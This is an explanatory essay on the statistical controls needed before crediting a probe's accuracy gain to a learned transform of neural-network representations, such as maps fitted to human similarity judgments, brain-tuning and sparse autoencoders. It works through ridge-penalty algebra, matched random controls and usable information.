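# Controls for Claims that a Learned Transform of Model Representations Improves a Probe

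## Probes, learned transforms and the claim to be tested

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. Probing is a common way to find out what information those numbers carry. A researcher records the activations for many inputs whose labels she knows, then trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe does well on inputs outside its training set, the activations carry information about the label in a form that a simple classifier can use.

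Before training a probe, some researchers pass the activations through a mapping fitted to other data, such as people's judgments of which pictures look alike, recordings of brain activity, or another network's activations. The probe's score often goes up, and they credit the rise to something the mapping learned, such as human-like structure or brain-like meaning. Whether they are right depends on what else the mapping changed, and it usually changes several things at once.

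In sentiment classification of film reviews, the input x is the text of a review and the label y is "positive" or "negative". The encoder f is the model under study, here a language model. The representation h = f(x) is the vector of activations that the encoder produces for x at a chosen layer, typically a few thousand numbers. A linear probe g multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the probe's weights but not the encoder. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, ran this experiment on three of Meta's Llama models, using the activations at the last token (word or word-piece) of each review. Linear probes reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. It helps that sentiment seems to lie roughly along a single direction in activation space. In *Linear Representations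 of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), several different fitting methods found nearly the same direction.

Now suppose the researcher asks readers which of three reviews is the odd one out. She fits a mapping T so that distances between the vectors T(h) match the readers' answers, and trains a fresh probe on T(h). It scores 93%. The mapping T is the transform, and the gain is

gain = score(g₁ on T(h)) − score(g₀ on h),

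or 3 points in this invented case. The second term is the no-transform baseline. The subscripts matter, because g₀ and g₁ are two separately trained probes of the same kind. The gain therefore compares two training runs, and anything that makes training go better on T(h), interesting or not, ends up in it.

### Three procedures that invite the same inference

In the cleanest case, the encoder stays frozen and the transform is a map fitted on its representations. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about photographs of 1,854 objects. They fitted a linear map, T(h) = Wh + b, so that similarities between transformed vectors would predict these choices. Two other terms in the objective kept W close to a multiple of the identity matrix and each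 image near its old neighbours. They then trained probes on five labelled images per class, with and without the map. For one version of CLIP, a model trained on paired images and text, accuracy at sorting images into thirteen broad categories rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. Average accuracy also rose, though some individual results got worse, such as another CLIP version's accuracy on a texture dataset, which fell from 67.8% to 66.7%.

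Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself. In *BrainWavLM*, Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the speech model WavLM to predict functional MRI recordings of three people listening to stories. They then removed the layer that predicted brain responses and trained linear probes on the remaining model's activations to predict GloVe vectors, a standard numerical representation of word meaning. These probes did better than probes on the original WavLM.

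The comparison here is between f(x) and f′(x), where f′ is the retrained encoder, so strictly speaking there is no T. A map T on frozen representations can only rearrange or discard what h already holds, so T(h) contains no information about y that h lacks. Any gain must come from making that information easier for the probe to use. (Information that a restricted class of predictors can extract is called usable information.) A retrained encoder, however, processes x again and may keep information that the original encoder discarded.

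A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a transform learned without a human or neural target. It is trained to rewrite h as a few active units out of a very large set, from which h can still be rebuilt. Researchers hope that single units will correspond to single concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a typical recipe for probing an SAE: run the activations through it, find the k units whose average activation differs most between positive and negative training examples, and train the probe on those k units only. The recipe uses the labels to select units, a step that a plain probe on h doesn't have. This complicates the inference people want to draw, that the SAE has isolated the concept.

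### The attribution claim

The statement that a gain is due to specific content that the transform learned is an attribution claim. It has three premises:

1. The probe improved.
2. The transform caused the improvement.
3. The cause was the named content, and nothing else that the transform brought along.

A positive gain on one test set supports the first premise only to the extent that the gain would hold up with another random seed or data split. The second premise requires that the two arms of the experiment differ only in the transform, which is not trivial to ensure, as a case below shows. The third premise is the most difficult to establish because a transform combines a shape (linear or not, wide or narrow), a training set, an objective with various penalties, and a target, and only the target has anything to do with humans or brains.

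Muttenthaler and colleagues explicitly make a claim of this kind, concluding that people organise visual concepts globally in a way that helps learning from few examples, and that adding this organisation to a network improves its performance. Their results show why the third premise needs more support. They also fitted a "naive" map to the same human answers without the terms that hold the map close to the original space. For the CLIP version above, both maps agreed with held-out human choices on 60.1% of triplets. Average few-shot accuracy was 67.7% with no transform, but fell to 47.6% with the naive map and rose to 69.9% with the constrained one. Agreement with human judgments is therefore not sufficient for a gain, and the constraints matter a good deal. The constraint that preserves neighbours also added data, since it used images from ImageNet, which is also the source of the thirteen-category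 task.

None of this refutes the claim, which may well be that human structure helps provided the local structure survives. To test the target itself, the team replaced each human answer with a different, wrong one and refitted the map, which then either changed nothing or made results worse. So not just any set of answers would work, but another sensible target, such as a taxonomy of objects compiled without a psychology experiment, might have worked as well as the human judgments.

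### Rival explanations

Seven other things can produce a gain, alone or together:

- Training usually penalises large probe weights, and a transform that stretches a useful direction of h lets the probe exploit that direction with smaller weights and so at a lower penalty.
- A nonlinear transform followed by a linear probe amounts to a nonlinear classifier of h, which can draw boundaries that no linear probe on h can draw.
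- The transform's training set may have contained examples or labels that the no-transform probe never had.
- Further training of an encoder, on almost anything, can shift its activations in a direction that happens to suit the probe.
- Any informative target might have taught the transform the same thing, in which case nothing about the gain is specific to humans or brains.
- The researchers may have tuned one arm harder, or given both arms settings that suit only one of them.
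- The difference may be chance.

The best penalty strength can differ between probes on raw activations and probes on a learned transform of them. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), the best setting of C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, was 0.1 for probes on SAE units and 0.001 for probes on raw activations. The two kinds of probe used different forms of penalty, so the hundredfold ratio is only a rough guide. Still, using the same C for both to make the comparison fair would have handicapped at least one of them.

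One case from medicine involves several of these explanations. Dani and Liebe (2026) reported that briefly retraining the last block of BIOT, an encoder for EEG recordings, on unlabelled data from the target dataset improved seizure detection from 46.9 to 83.1 (area under the ROC curve times 100, where 50 is chance). Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, examined the released code. It gave the baseline probe the pretrained encoder but started the retraining from random weights. Random weights happened to work very well on the two patients in the test set. In one comparison, a probe on a random BIOT scored 90.1, against 55.0 on the pretrained one. When both arms started from the pretrained weights, retraining changed the score by −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to +2.6. No configuration they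 tried reproduced the whole original table, so this account of the published figure is an inference, though a rather persuasive one.

On a second dataset, Siena, BIOT did show a gain of 9.2 points with matched starting weights. Johny and Sankoorikal then retrained the encoder on random noise instead of EEG and got a gain of 7.6 points. Next they tuned the probes properly, using the same search over 30 settings for every arm. The score without retraining rose from 51.3 to 73.6, and the gain from retraining on EEG shrank to 1.7 points, with an interval from −1.0 to +4.4 after allowing for overlap between the training sets. Most of the apparent benefit of learning from patients' EEG therefore came from a badly trained probe.

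Vattikonda and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of the speech model WavLM to predict the activations that LLaMA, a text model, produces from transcripts of the same stories. By the output layer, this copy scored about the same on the word-meaning probe as the brain-tuned copy, although the brain-tuned copy improved more evenly across layers. The researchers take this as a sign that brain recordings are as effective a source of meaning as explicit supervision from a language model. That's a fair reading, but the result also means that the rise in the probe's score isn't evidence of anything specific to brains.

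### Controls, and how probing came to need them

Here, a control is a comparison condition that removes one component and keeps the rest. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) includes a simple example, which uses a probe to identify which alteration produced a given version of an image. Appending a learned vector to the representation raised the probe's accuracy from 59.48% to 79.07%. Appending a random vector of the same length instead did not change the accuracy. The random vector keeps the extra dimensions but removes the learned content, so extra dimensions alone cannot explain the gain. Testing whether a vector trained for some other purpose would have worked equally well requires a different control.

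Each control removes only one factor, so a serious attribution claim tends to need several. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, compared their brain-tuned speech models with models tuned on scrambled brain recordings (the same data, paired with the wrong audio), on the audio alone, and on the activations of other models. Tuning on the audio alone left performance roughly unchanged, which counts against further training as the explanation in their setting. Tuning on a text model's activations helped on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most. However, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, note that controls with shuffled targets sometimes reproduce much of the benefit that other groups report from aligning networks with neural data.

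Early probing studies made few such comparisons. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) survey of the method in language research, traces it to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Over the next few years, others extended it to sentence vectors, translation systems and image models. Many of them took a high score as a sign that the network had learned the property. Belinkov asks what one should make of a score of 87.8, which can't be interpreted without a comparison. Researchers first compared probe scores with those from always guessing the most common label, then with those from simpler word vectors, and then with those from the same network with random weights. Probes could decode a significant amount from the random networks too, which complicated the comparison. Others worried that the probe was memorising its training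 set and built control tasks with random labels to measure this.

Belinkov writes probing performance as a function of four things: the probe, the encoder, the data that trained the encoder and the data that trained the probe. A learned transform adds two more, the transform and the data that trained it. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, and that better controls allow relative ones. A gain is a relative claim and is safe as a measurement, but attributing it to the transform adds a causal claim about one of the six factors.

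Recent work usually includes some control on the probe or the encoder. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) and *Refit the Probe* (2026) train probes on shuffled labels, which shows whether the probe could have scored well without any real signal. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares trained image encoders with raw pixels and with untrained encoders, and the comparison with untrained encoders shows how much training contributed. These controls don't vary T. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to doing so by comparing probes on 20 selected SAE units with probes on 20 randomly chosen active units and on the full activation. The random units come from the same SAE but aren't selected by label, and the full activation is the baseline without a transform.

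## How a linear transform can help a linear probe

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear map to human judgments and trained linear probes on its output. Applying one linear function after another gives a linear function, so the map cannot have let the probes draw any boundary they could not have drawn without it. Accuracy rose anyway because of how researchers train probes, and the details of that training also show what a fair random control for a linear transform would be.

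### The same classifiers, penalised differently

Let A be the matrix of the map. (Their map also adds a constant vector b, but the probe's own constant term absorbs it.) A probe on Ah with weights v computes

vᵀ(Ah) = (Aᵀv)ᵀh,

and a probe on h with weights w = Aᵀv computes exactly the same number. If A is invertible, every w has its own v, namely v = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, so the two probes choose from the same set of classifiers. Suppose that training minimises the error on the training examples and nothing else, and that a single set of weights does this best. Then both probes make identical predictions on every input, and the gain is zero.

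The second condition often fails. The larger CLIP models in the study represent each image as 768 numbers, and the probe in the thirteen-category task had only 65 training images, five per category. With more weights than examples, many weight vectors can fit the training set perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one results. Gradient descent on squared error, started from zero, converges to the shortest. The shortest v doesn't generally correspond to the shortest w, so a map can change the result even without an explicit penalty.

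Most probes do have an explicit penalty. The simplest case is ridge regression, which minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − vᵀAhᵢ)² + λ‖v‖²,

where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets how heavily they count. Now substitute v = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. The error term becomes Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵀhᵢ)², in which A no longer appears, and the penalty becomes

λ wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹w.

A ridge probe on Ah is therefore a probe on h with a different penalty. The derivation doesn't depend on squared error, so it also applies to logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights, which Muttenthaler's team used.

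To see what the new penalty does, factor the map as A = UΣQᵀ (its singular value decomposition). The columns q₁, q₂, … of Q are perpendicular directions in the space of h. The map stretches each direction qⱼ by a factor σⱼ, its singular value, and then U rotates the result. In these terms the penalty is

λ Σⱼ (qⱼᵀw)² / σⱼ².

The penalty on using a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its length, so tripling the length cuts the penalty to a ninth. The penalty does not depend on U.

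This kind of penalty is usually interpreted as a prior, an assumption about the weights made before seeing any labels. Plain ridge regression assumes that the weights are normally distributed around zero with the same variance in every direction. With the map, the assumed variance in direction qⱼ is proportional to σⱼ². So A acts as a guess about which directions of h will matter for the label, and if the guess is good, the probe needs fewer training examples.

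### A worked example

Take two uncorrelated features with mean zero and variance one, a penalty of λ = 10, and the map A = diag(3, 1/3), which triples the first feature and divides the second by three. With n training examples, ridge regression multiplies each weight that an unpenalised probe would have found by a shrinkage factor,

s = n / (n + λ/σ²),

where σ is the stretch of that feature. At n = 10 and without the map, both factors are 10/20 = 0.5. With the map they are 0.9 and 0.1. At n = 10,000 all of them exceed 0.99.

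Whether the map helps depends on which feature determines the label. Suppose the label equals one of the two features plus noise of variance one. Excluding the noise that no probe could predict, the probe's expected squared error is the sum of (1 − s)², from shrinking the weight on the feature that determines the label, and s²/n for each feature, from noise in the training labels.

| Training examples | Map | Shrinkage factors | Excess error if the label follows feature 1 | Excess error if the label follows feature 2 |
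|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | A | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | none | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | A | 0.9999, 0.991 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |

With ten examples, the right map cuts the probe's error by more than two thirds and the wrong one almost triples it, but with ten thousand examples either map hardly changes the error.

Some of the advantage in the second row comes from the map's overall scale rather than from direction. A penalty of λ = 10 is about the best value for the probe on Ah, but the probe on h does best with λ = 2, which lowers its error from 0.30 to 0.17. Tuning the baseline removes almost two thirds of the map's advantage. Multiplying A by a constant c has the same effect as dividing λ by c², so a map can lower the error at a fixed λ through its overall scale alone. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose the penalty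 by cross-validation from eleven values, each ten times the last, which should remove most of this problem from their few-shot results.

The formula predicts that gains from an invertible linear map will fade as the probe gets more labels, at a rate that depends on the representation. For a feature with variance s², n becomes n·s² in the formula, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many examples to reach the same factor. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a few thousand labels may be too few for the gains to fade in low-variance directions.

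The prediction also assumes that test inputs come from the same population as training inputs. If the training images of "dog" include only small dogs, some directions may hardly vary in training but still matter at test time. More pictures of small dogs won't fix that, so the map's influence can persist as labels are added. When the two populations match, a gain that holds steady as the number of labels grows into the tens of thousands suggests some other mechanism, such as a nonlinear transform.

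As σⱼ approaches zero, the penalty on direction qⱼ grows without bound and the probe's weight there goes to zero. When σⱼ = 0, the map is low-rank, so it is no longer invertible and discards that direction. For example, with A = diag(3, 0) and a label that follows the second feature, the probe's excess error can't fall below 1 however many examples it gets. Discarding directions can still help when labels are scarce and those directions hold mostly noise, because the probe has fewer weights to estimate. With plenty of labels, the probe can at best match the baseline.

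### A random map with the same stretches

The obvious random control is to replace the learned A with a random matrix. A random rotation does not work as this control for a ridge probe, even though it scrambles every coordinate and loses no information. For a rotation, AᵀA is the identity matrix, so the penalty λ wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹w reduces to λ‖w‖² and the probe is unchanged. The algebra therefore guarantees that a random rotation gives no gain, and observing this is not evidence about the learned map.

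A square matrix of independent random numbers has the opposite defect. Its singular values range from nearly zero to about twice their typical size, so it imposes strong, arbitrary penalties of its own. The learned map could beat it because it stretches the right directions, or only because its stretches are milder.

The control that separates the two keeps the singular values and randomises the directions they apply to. From A = UΣQᵀ, build

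A′ = UΣRᵀ,

where R is a random rotation. The probe on A′h faces the same set of penalties as the probe on Ah, attached to random directions. Since any one draw could be lucky, the researcher should repeat this with many rotations and tune λ afresh for each. If A does no better than the typical A′, its choice of directions contributed nothing. If A beats nearly all of them, the directions matter, though this doesn't yet show that they are human or brain-like. A map could also do well simply by amplifying the directions in which h varies most, and nobody needs human data to find those. A tougher version of the control therefore assigns the largest singular values to the leading principal components of h, the perpendicular directions that account for most of its variance.

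### Learning the stretches from human judgments

The transform behind these gains first appeared in Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*. The data were 1.46 million odd-one-out answers about photographs. Picking one photograph implies that the other two form the most similar pair. The team scored the similarity of images i and j after the map as

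Sᵢⱼ = (Ahᵢ)ᵀ(Ahⱼ) = hᵢᵀ(AᵀA)hⱼ,

and modelled the probability that a person treats a and b as the most similar pair among i, j and k as

p = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

They then chose A to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, with a penalty on the sum of its squared entries. The similarity score contains the matrix AᵀA, and the ridge penalty contains its inverse. The human answers therefore determine exactly the part of the map that affects a penalised probe, and for such a probe the learned map is a prior, derived from people's judgments, over directions.

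In 2022 the question was whether networks could be brought closer to people's similarity judgments at all. Maps fitted on some of the objects improved agreement on held-out objects, and also on two datasets for which other people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. The models trained on the largest and most varied data reached 60% to 61.5% agreement, against a ceiling of about 67% set by people's own inconsistency. Agreement correlated only weakly with ImageNet classification accuracy (0.10 before the map and 0.22 after it), so it was unclear whether the map would help a classifier.

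Results from 2023 showed that the original version, by then called the naive transform, made few-shot classification much worse. The derivation suggests why. The sum of squared entries of A equals the sum of its squared singular values, so the penalty shrinks each singular value towards zero unless fitting the human answers requires otherwise. Those answers were about random triplets of objects, which people mostly judge by broad category and rarely by finer distinctions such as cat breed. The penalty therefore shrinks the directions that carry fine distinctions, and a probe that later relies on those directions incurs a very large penalty. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each ImageNet validation image's nearest neighbour before and after the naive transform and found that it stayed the same for 12.2% of images.

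Their first repair was to penalise the distance between A and a multiple of the identity matrix, cI, with c left free. The human answers determine only AᵀA, so the fit can pick whichever output rotation makes this penalty smallest, and at that point the penalty equals

Σⱼ (σⱼ − σ̄)²,

the spread of the singular values around their mean σ̄. Directions that the human answers say nothing about now keep an average stretch instead of vanishing. This "global" transform preserved the nearest neighbour for 73.7% of images. The final version, the global-local or gLocal transform, adds a term computed on ImageNet images. For each image it turns the similarities to all the others into a probability distribution, once before the map and once after, and penalises the difference. That raised the figure to 76.3%. The large-scale arrangement still followed the human data: in its ten leading principal components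 the gLocal space resembled the naive one, and in the remaining 758 it was closer to the original.

The previous section raised the worry that gLocal's neighbour-preserving term brings in extra images from the same source as some of the test tasks. The other repaired version, the global transform, uses no ImageNet images. For the CLIP model discussed in that section, the global transform's average few-shot accuracy was 69.92% and gLocal's was 69.91%. For the other three CLIP models, gLocal was ahead by 0.3 to 0.6 points. So the extra images explain at most a small part of the average gain.

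### Where the map helped and where it hurt

If the map is a prior that favours broad categories, it should help most when the labels are broad categories. The few-shot results mostly fit this prediction. The table shows the gain from the gLocal transform, in percentage points, with five labelled images per class, for two versions of CLIP and for ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet.

| Task | CLIP, OpenAI's data | CLIP, LAION-2B data | ResNet-50 |
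|---|---|---|---|
| 13 broad categories (Entity-13) | +6.60 | +5.26 | +9.91 |
| 30 broad categories (Entity-30) | +3.05 | +2.29 | +3.95 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses | +1.51 | +1.05 | −1.51 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | +1.26 | +1.00 | −2.91 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | +0.81 | −0.53 | −3.24 |
| Textures (DTD) | +0.43 | −1.05 | −2.53 |

The gains are largest in the top two rows and small or negative in the bottom two. The top two tasks have broad labels, but their test images also come from subclasses that are absent from the training images. The CIFAR-100 superclasses are broad too, but that task has no deliberate split of this kind, and the gain is only 1 or 2 points for CLIP and negative for ResNet-50. The shift between training and test data may well account for more of the benefit than the breadth of the labels.

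ResNet-50 has both the largest gain and the largest losses in the table. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet classifiers may not represent the concepts people use to organise objects. A linear map could not add missing concepts, since it can only transform what is already in h.

The results partly supported the prediction about label counts. The transform helped most with the fewest labelled images, but the CLIP models kept a stable improvement as the number grew. On the full thousand-class ImageNet task, two of the four CLIP models improved and the other two showed no significant difference. These were all few-shot tests, so they can't show whether the remaining gains would disappear with abundant labels.

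The team also tested anomaly detection, where the system sees images of one "normal" class and must flag anything else. Their detector had no probe and scored each test image by its average cosine distance to the five nearest normal images. A map changes those distances directly, so the argument that its effect fades with more examples doesn't carry over. For CLIP trained on OpenAI's data, the map raised the area under the ROC curve (times 100) from 91.41 to 97.19 on CIFAR-100, and from 73.69 to 87.11 on a version where the test images came from unseen subclasses. On CIFAR-10, the map lowered the score of a CLIP trained on LAION-400M from an already high 98.80 to 98.39, and that of ResNet-50 from 94.74 to 89.74. Even the naive transform raised the OpenAI CLIP's average score from 90.16 to 92.79, compared with 95.19 for gLocal, perhaps because spotting an anomaly seldom requires fine distinctions.

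The gLocal transform may also have improved the distances partly by centring the vectors. In the original space of that CLIP model, the cosine distance between a cat and a traffic light was 0.285, slightly less than the 0.303 between curry and scrambled egg. After the transform, the distances were 0.98 and 0.40, which is much more sensible. But when even unrelated objects are as close as 0.285, their vectors probably share a large common component, and subtracting the average vector would also push unrelated pairs towards a distance of 1. The constant b in the map can do this. Centring wouldn't affect a probe, but it would affect a detector based on cosine distance. It takes one line of code and no human judgments, and the published comparisons don't include it.

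The largest gain in any of the tables came from combining the map with Tip-Adapter, a few-shot method that compares images with both labelled examples and text descriptions of the classes. This gain is among the least informative. On CIFAR-100, the map raised the accuracy of CLIP trained on OpenAI's data from 45.79% to 64.51%, but the ordinary probe scored 72.22% on the same representation without the map. The team took Tip-Adapter's two settings from earlier work on ImageNet, and these may have suited the transformed space less badly than the original one. With the same settings and CLIP trained on LAION-400M, the map lowered accuracy on all six tasks.

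### Which controls the team ran

The team chose the transform's settings by how well it predicted held-out human answers, so they did not tune it on the classification tasks. Many other studies lack this safeguard. The team also ran two controls.

The first control is the one from the previous section, in which the map is fitted to wrong answers. For all the CLIP models, this map did slightly worse than no map and much worse than gLocal. The comparison is not neutral, because answers that always avoid the human choice carry a good deal of information about human similarity, with the sign reversed. A map fitted to them moves similar things apart, so we would expect it to do worse than the baseline. The control also does not hold the singular values fixed. Where the fit left the representation unchanged, the control could not test the effect of stretching it.

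For the second control, they dropped the human answers from the objective and kept only the terms that hold the map near the original space. They report, without giving figures, that this did not improve performance. It could not have, because without the human answers a multiple of the identity matrix satisfies both remaining terms perfectly, and a probe with a tuned penalty gives the same result on a rescaled h as on h.

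They did not test a random map, with or without matched singular values, or a map trained on answers shuffled between triplets. Their results are good evidence that a map fitted to human answers helps CLIP with broad categories and few labels, and that reversing those answers removes the benefit. But they did not measure how much of the gain a map with the same stretches in random directions would have produced. The algebra suggests not much, because stretching random directions mostly spreads the penalty around, but this is a guess that an easy experiment could test.

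### Random projections that rival learned ones

Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025) compare low-rank maps directly in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*. They fine-tuned three networks, each on a classification task, then froze them and trained a linear classifier on a compressed version of each network's final representation. They tried three ways of compressing it: a matrix of random numbers, the leading principal components, and a matrix trained together with the classifier.

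| Network and task | Size | No map | Random | Principal components | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 2048 → 512 | 82.40% | 81.20% | 81.30% | 80.56% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 2048 → 128 | 82.40% | 80.19% | 81.21% | 80.51% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-100 | 768 → 64 | 94.02% | 93.28% | 93.98% | 93.42% |
| BERT-base, MNLI (text) | 768 → 64 | 83.74% | 83.64% | 83.70% | 83.98% |

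The random matrix stays within about a point of the others throughout. A study that reported only the learned column could easily have credited the training, even though randomly chosen directions worked just as well.

The conditions favoured random maps, though. Each network had already been fine-tuned on the labels the classifier was to predict, which tends to pull the classes into clusters that stay separate under almost any projection. The classifier also had the full training set, so by the ridge argument a prior over directions could add little. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov used a single random seed, which makes differences of a few tenths of a point hard to interpret.

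A linear classifier for 100 classes never needs more than 100 directions, so a trained 512-dimensional projection followed by a classifier can reproduce any linear classifier on the full representation. The learned projection's shortfall of 1.84 points on ResNet-50 must therefore come from the training. The paper attributes it to overfitting, and training for five epochs with fixed hyperparameters may have contributed.

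These maps preserved performance but did little to improve it, which is the most important point for attribution claims. Of the 36 compressed versions, 27 scored below the untransformed baseline, and the other nine beat it by at most a quarter of a point. The result shows that a random map can match a learned one at preserving the information a probe uses. It doesn't show whether random maps would rival learned ones in the setting Muttenthaler's team studied, where labels were few, the network had not been trained on the task, and the gain to be explained was several points.

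### Does being more human-like help in general?

Another line of evidence leaves the transform out and compares networks that happen to agree with people to different degrees. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, measured 491 image models against more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. They started from a theoretical argument. Suppose a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this or to that?", and the student's own sense of similarity disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction ε of such questions. Each answer then conveys

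C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.53 bits, and at ε = 0.5 it is zero. At ε = 0.9 it is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that most answers come out reversed can reverse them back. Few-shot learning should therefore be best at high and low alignment and worst in between.

The data showed such a U-shape. Models with high alignment did best on few-shot CIFAR-100, and those with low alignment beat the middle group, after a correction for ImageNet accuracy. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variance in one-shot performance. The data fit the theory less closely than this suggests, because the statistical test put the bottom of the U at the average alignment of the 491 models, whereas the theory puts it at 50% disagreement.

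The models also differed in many ways besides alignment. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet raised both alignment and few-shot accuracy, as did training a model to imitate another. One family, BEiT, combined very low alignment with high few-shot accuracy. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. The naive transform is a clear exception to alignment being sufficient, since it had high agreement but poor few-shot results. For controls, it matters more that alignment isn't necessary. If networks can get good few-shot performance without resembling people, a gain that accompanies human-like structure may have come from something else.

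The Berlin and Google team has since extended the approach beyond linear maps in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), which Google DeepMind (2025) announced as a *Nature* paper. They first fitted a linear map to SigLIP, a large image–text model, again with a penalty for straying from the identity matrix, which raised its agreement with people from 44.24% to 61.7%. They then used the transformed model to label ten million triplets of ImageNet images by similarity, and fine-tuned other networks to reproduce those labels while staying close to their original weights. With one labelled image per class, linear probes on the fine-tuned networks improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, accuracy also rose for every model,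 by up to 9.5 points.

These gains are broader than those of 2023, and harder to attribute. The fine-tuned networks learn from SigLIP as well as from people, and SigLIP was trained on far more varied data than, say, a network trained only on ImageNet. Comparing them with a network fine-tuned in the same way on a teacher without the human-fitted map would separate the two influences. The team did build an unaligned model for comparison, and where it and the aligned model disagreed about similarity, every participant agreed more often with the aligned one. This links the human data to the change in similarity judgments, but linking the data to the one-shot gains requires showing that the aligned model also has higher probe accuracy than the unaligned one. The ridge derivation can't help here, because fine-tuning changes the network's nonlinear processing of the image, so a linear probe on the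 result may succeed where no linear probe on the original representation could.

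## Nonlinear transforms and randomly initialised controls

With unlimited labels, and with test inputs from the same population as the training inputs, an invertible linear map gives a linear probe no gain. A nonlinear transform can still give one, and it does so without adding any information about the label. The data-processing inequality states this limit exactly. If T takes only h as its input, then

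I(Y; T(H)) ≤ I(Y; H),

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the capital letters stand for quantities that vary from input to input. If T is invertible, the two sides are equal.

The inequality holds however T was obtained. Even if T was trained on millions of human judgments, it is a fixed function after training, and its output for a new image depends only on that image's h.

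The condition that T takes only h is easy to break. SAE studies often average each unit over all the tokens of a text, while many probes on raw activations use only the last token, so comparing the two gives the SAE probe extra input. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, probes on 20 SAE units from Google's Gemma-2-2B averaged 80.5% over four text-classification tasks when they used the mean over up to 64 tokens, and 71.5% when they used the last token. Averaging over tokens, rather than the SAE, accounts for this 9-point difference.

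### Usable information and what probes measure

Mutual information describes an ideal observer who can compute anything. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead defined information relative to a class V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Let L_V(Y | H) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V reaches when given h, and L_V(Y) the lowest it reaches without any input. The usable information is

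I_V(H → Y) = L_V(Y) − L_V(Y | H).

When V contains every function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. When V is smaller, the data-processing inequality can fail, so T(H) can hold more usable information than H. Unlike an invertible linear T, a nonlinear T changes which functions of h the probe can compute, so the gain can persist however many labels the probe gets.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) disagree that a probe should be restricted in this way. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, they treat probing as estimating mutual information. Because every probe gives an estimate that is too low, they advise researchers to use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. On this view, a gain from a transform of frozen representations shows only that the probe on h was too weak.

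The usual reply is that people want to know how easily information can be extracted. A sentence contains at least as much information about its own grammar as any network's representation of it. An ideal probe would therefore score the same on the raw text, a trained network and a random network, provided that neither network discards anything relevant, and the scores would not show what training achieved. Pimentel himself, with other colleagues, took up a version of this point in *Pareto Probing* (2020), which weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

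The reply seems right for judging gains, but its drawback is that usable information depends on V, which the researcher chooses. A gain for linear probes may disappear for probes with one hidden layer, so a claim about a gain always applies to a particular transform and class of probes together.

### A label that no linear probe can read

Suppose h has two coordinates, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. In the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the label is "same" if the coordinates are equal and "different" if they aren't.

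A linear probe computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b and predicts "same" when the total is positive. To classify all four inputs correctly, it must give positive totals at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative totals at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The totals in each pair add up to 2b, so b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. The best linear probe gets three of the four inputs right, but in log loss no linear probe does better than assigning each label a probability of one half everywhere. The mutual information between h and the label is one bit, but the information usable by a linear probe is zero.

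Now consider the quantity

|h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|,

which is 2 when the coordinates are equal and −2 when they differ. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Four units therefore suffice: ReLU(h₁ + h₂), ReLU(−h₁ − h₂), ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and ReLU(h₂ − h₁). A linear probe on them with weights 1, 1, −1 and −1 classifies every input correctly, and the usable information rises from zero to one bit.

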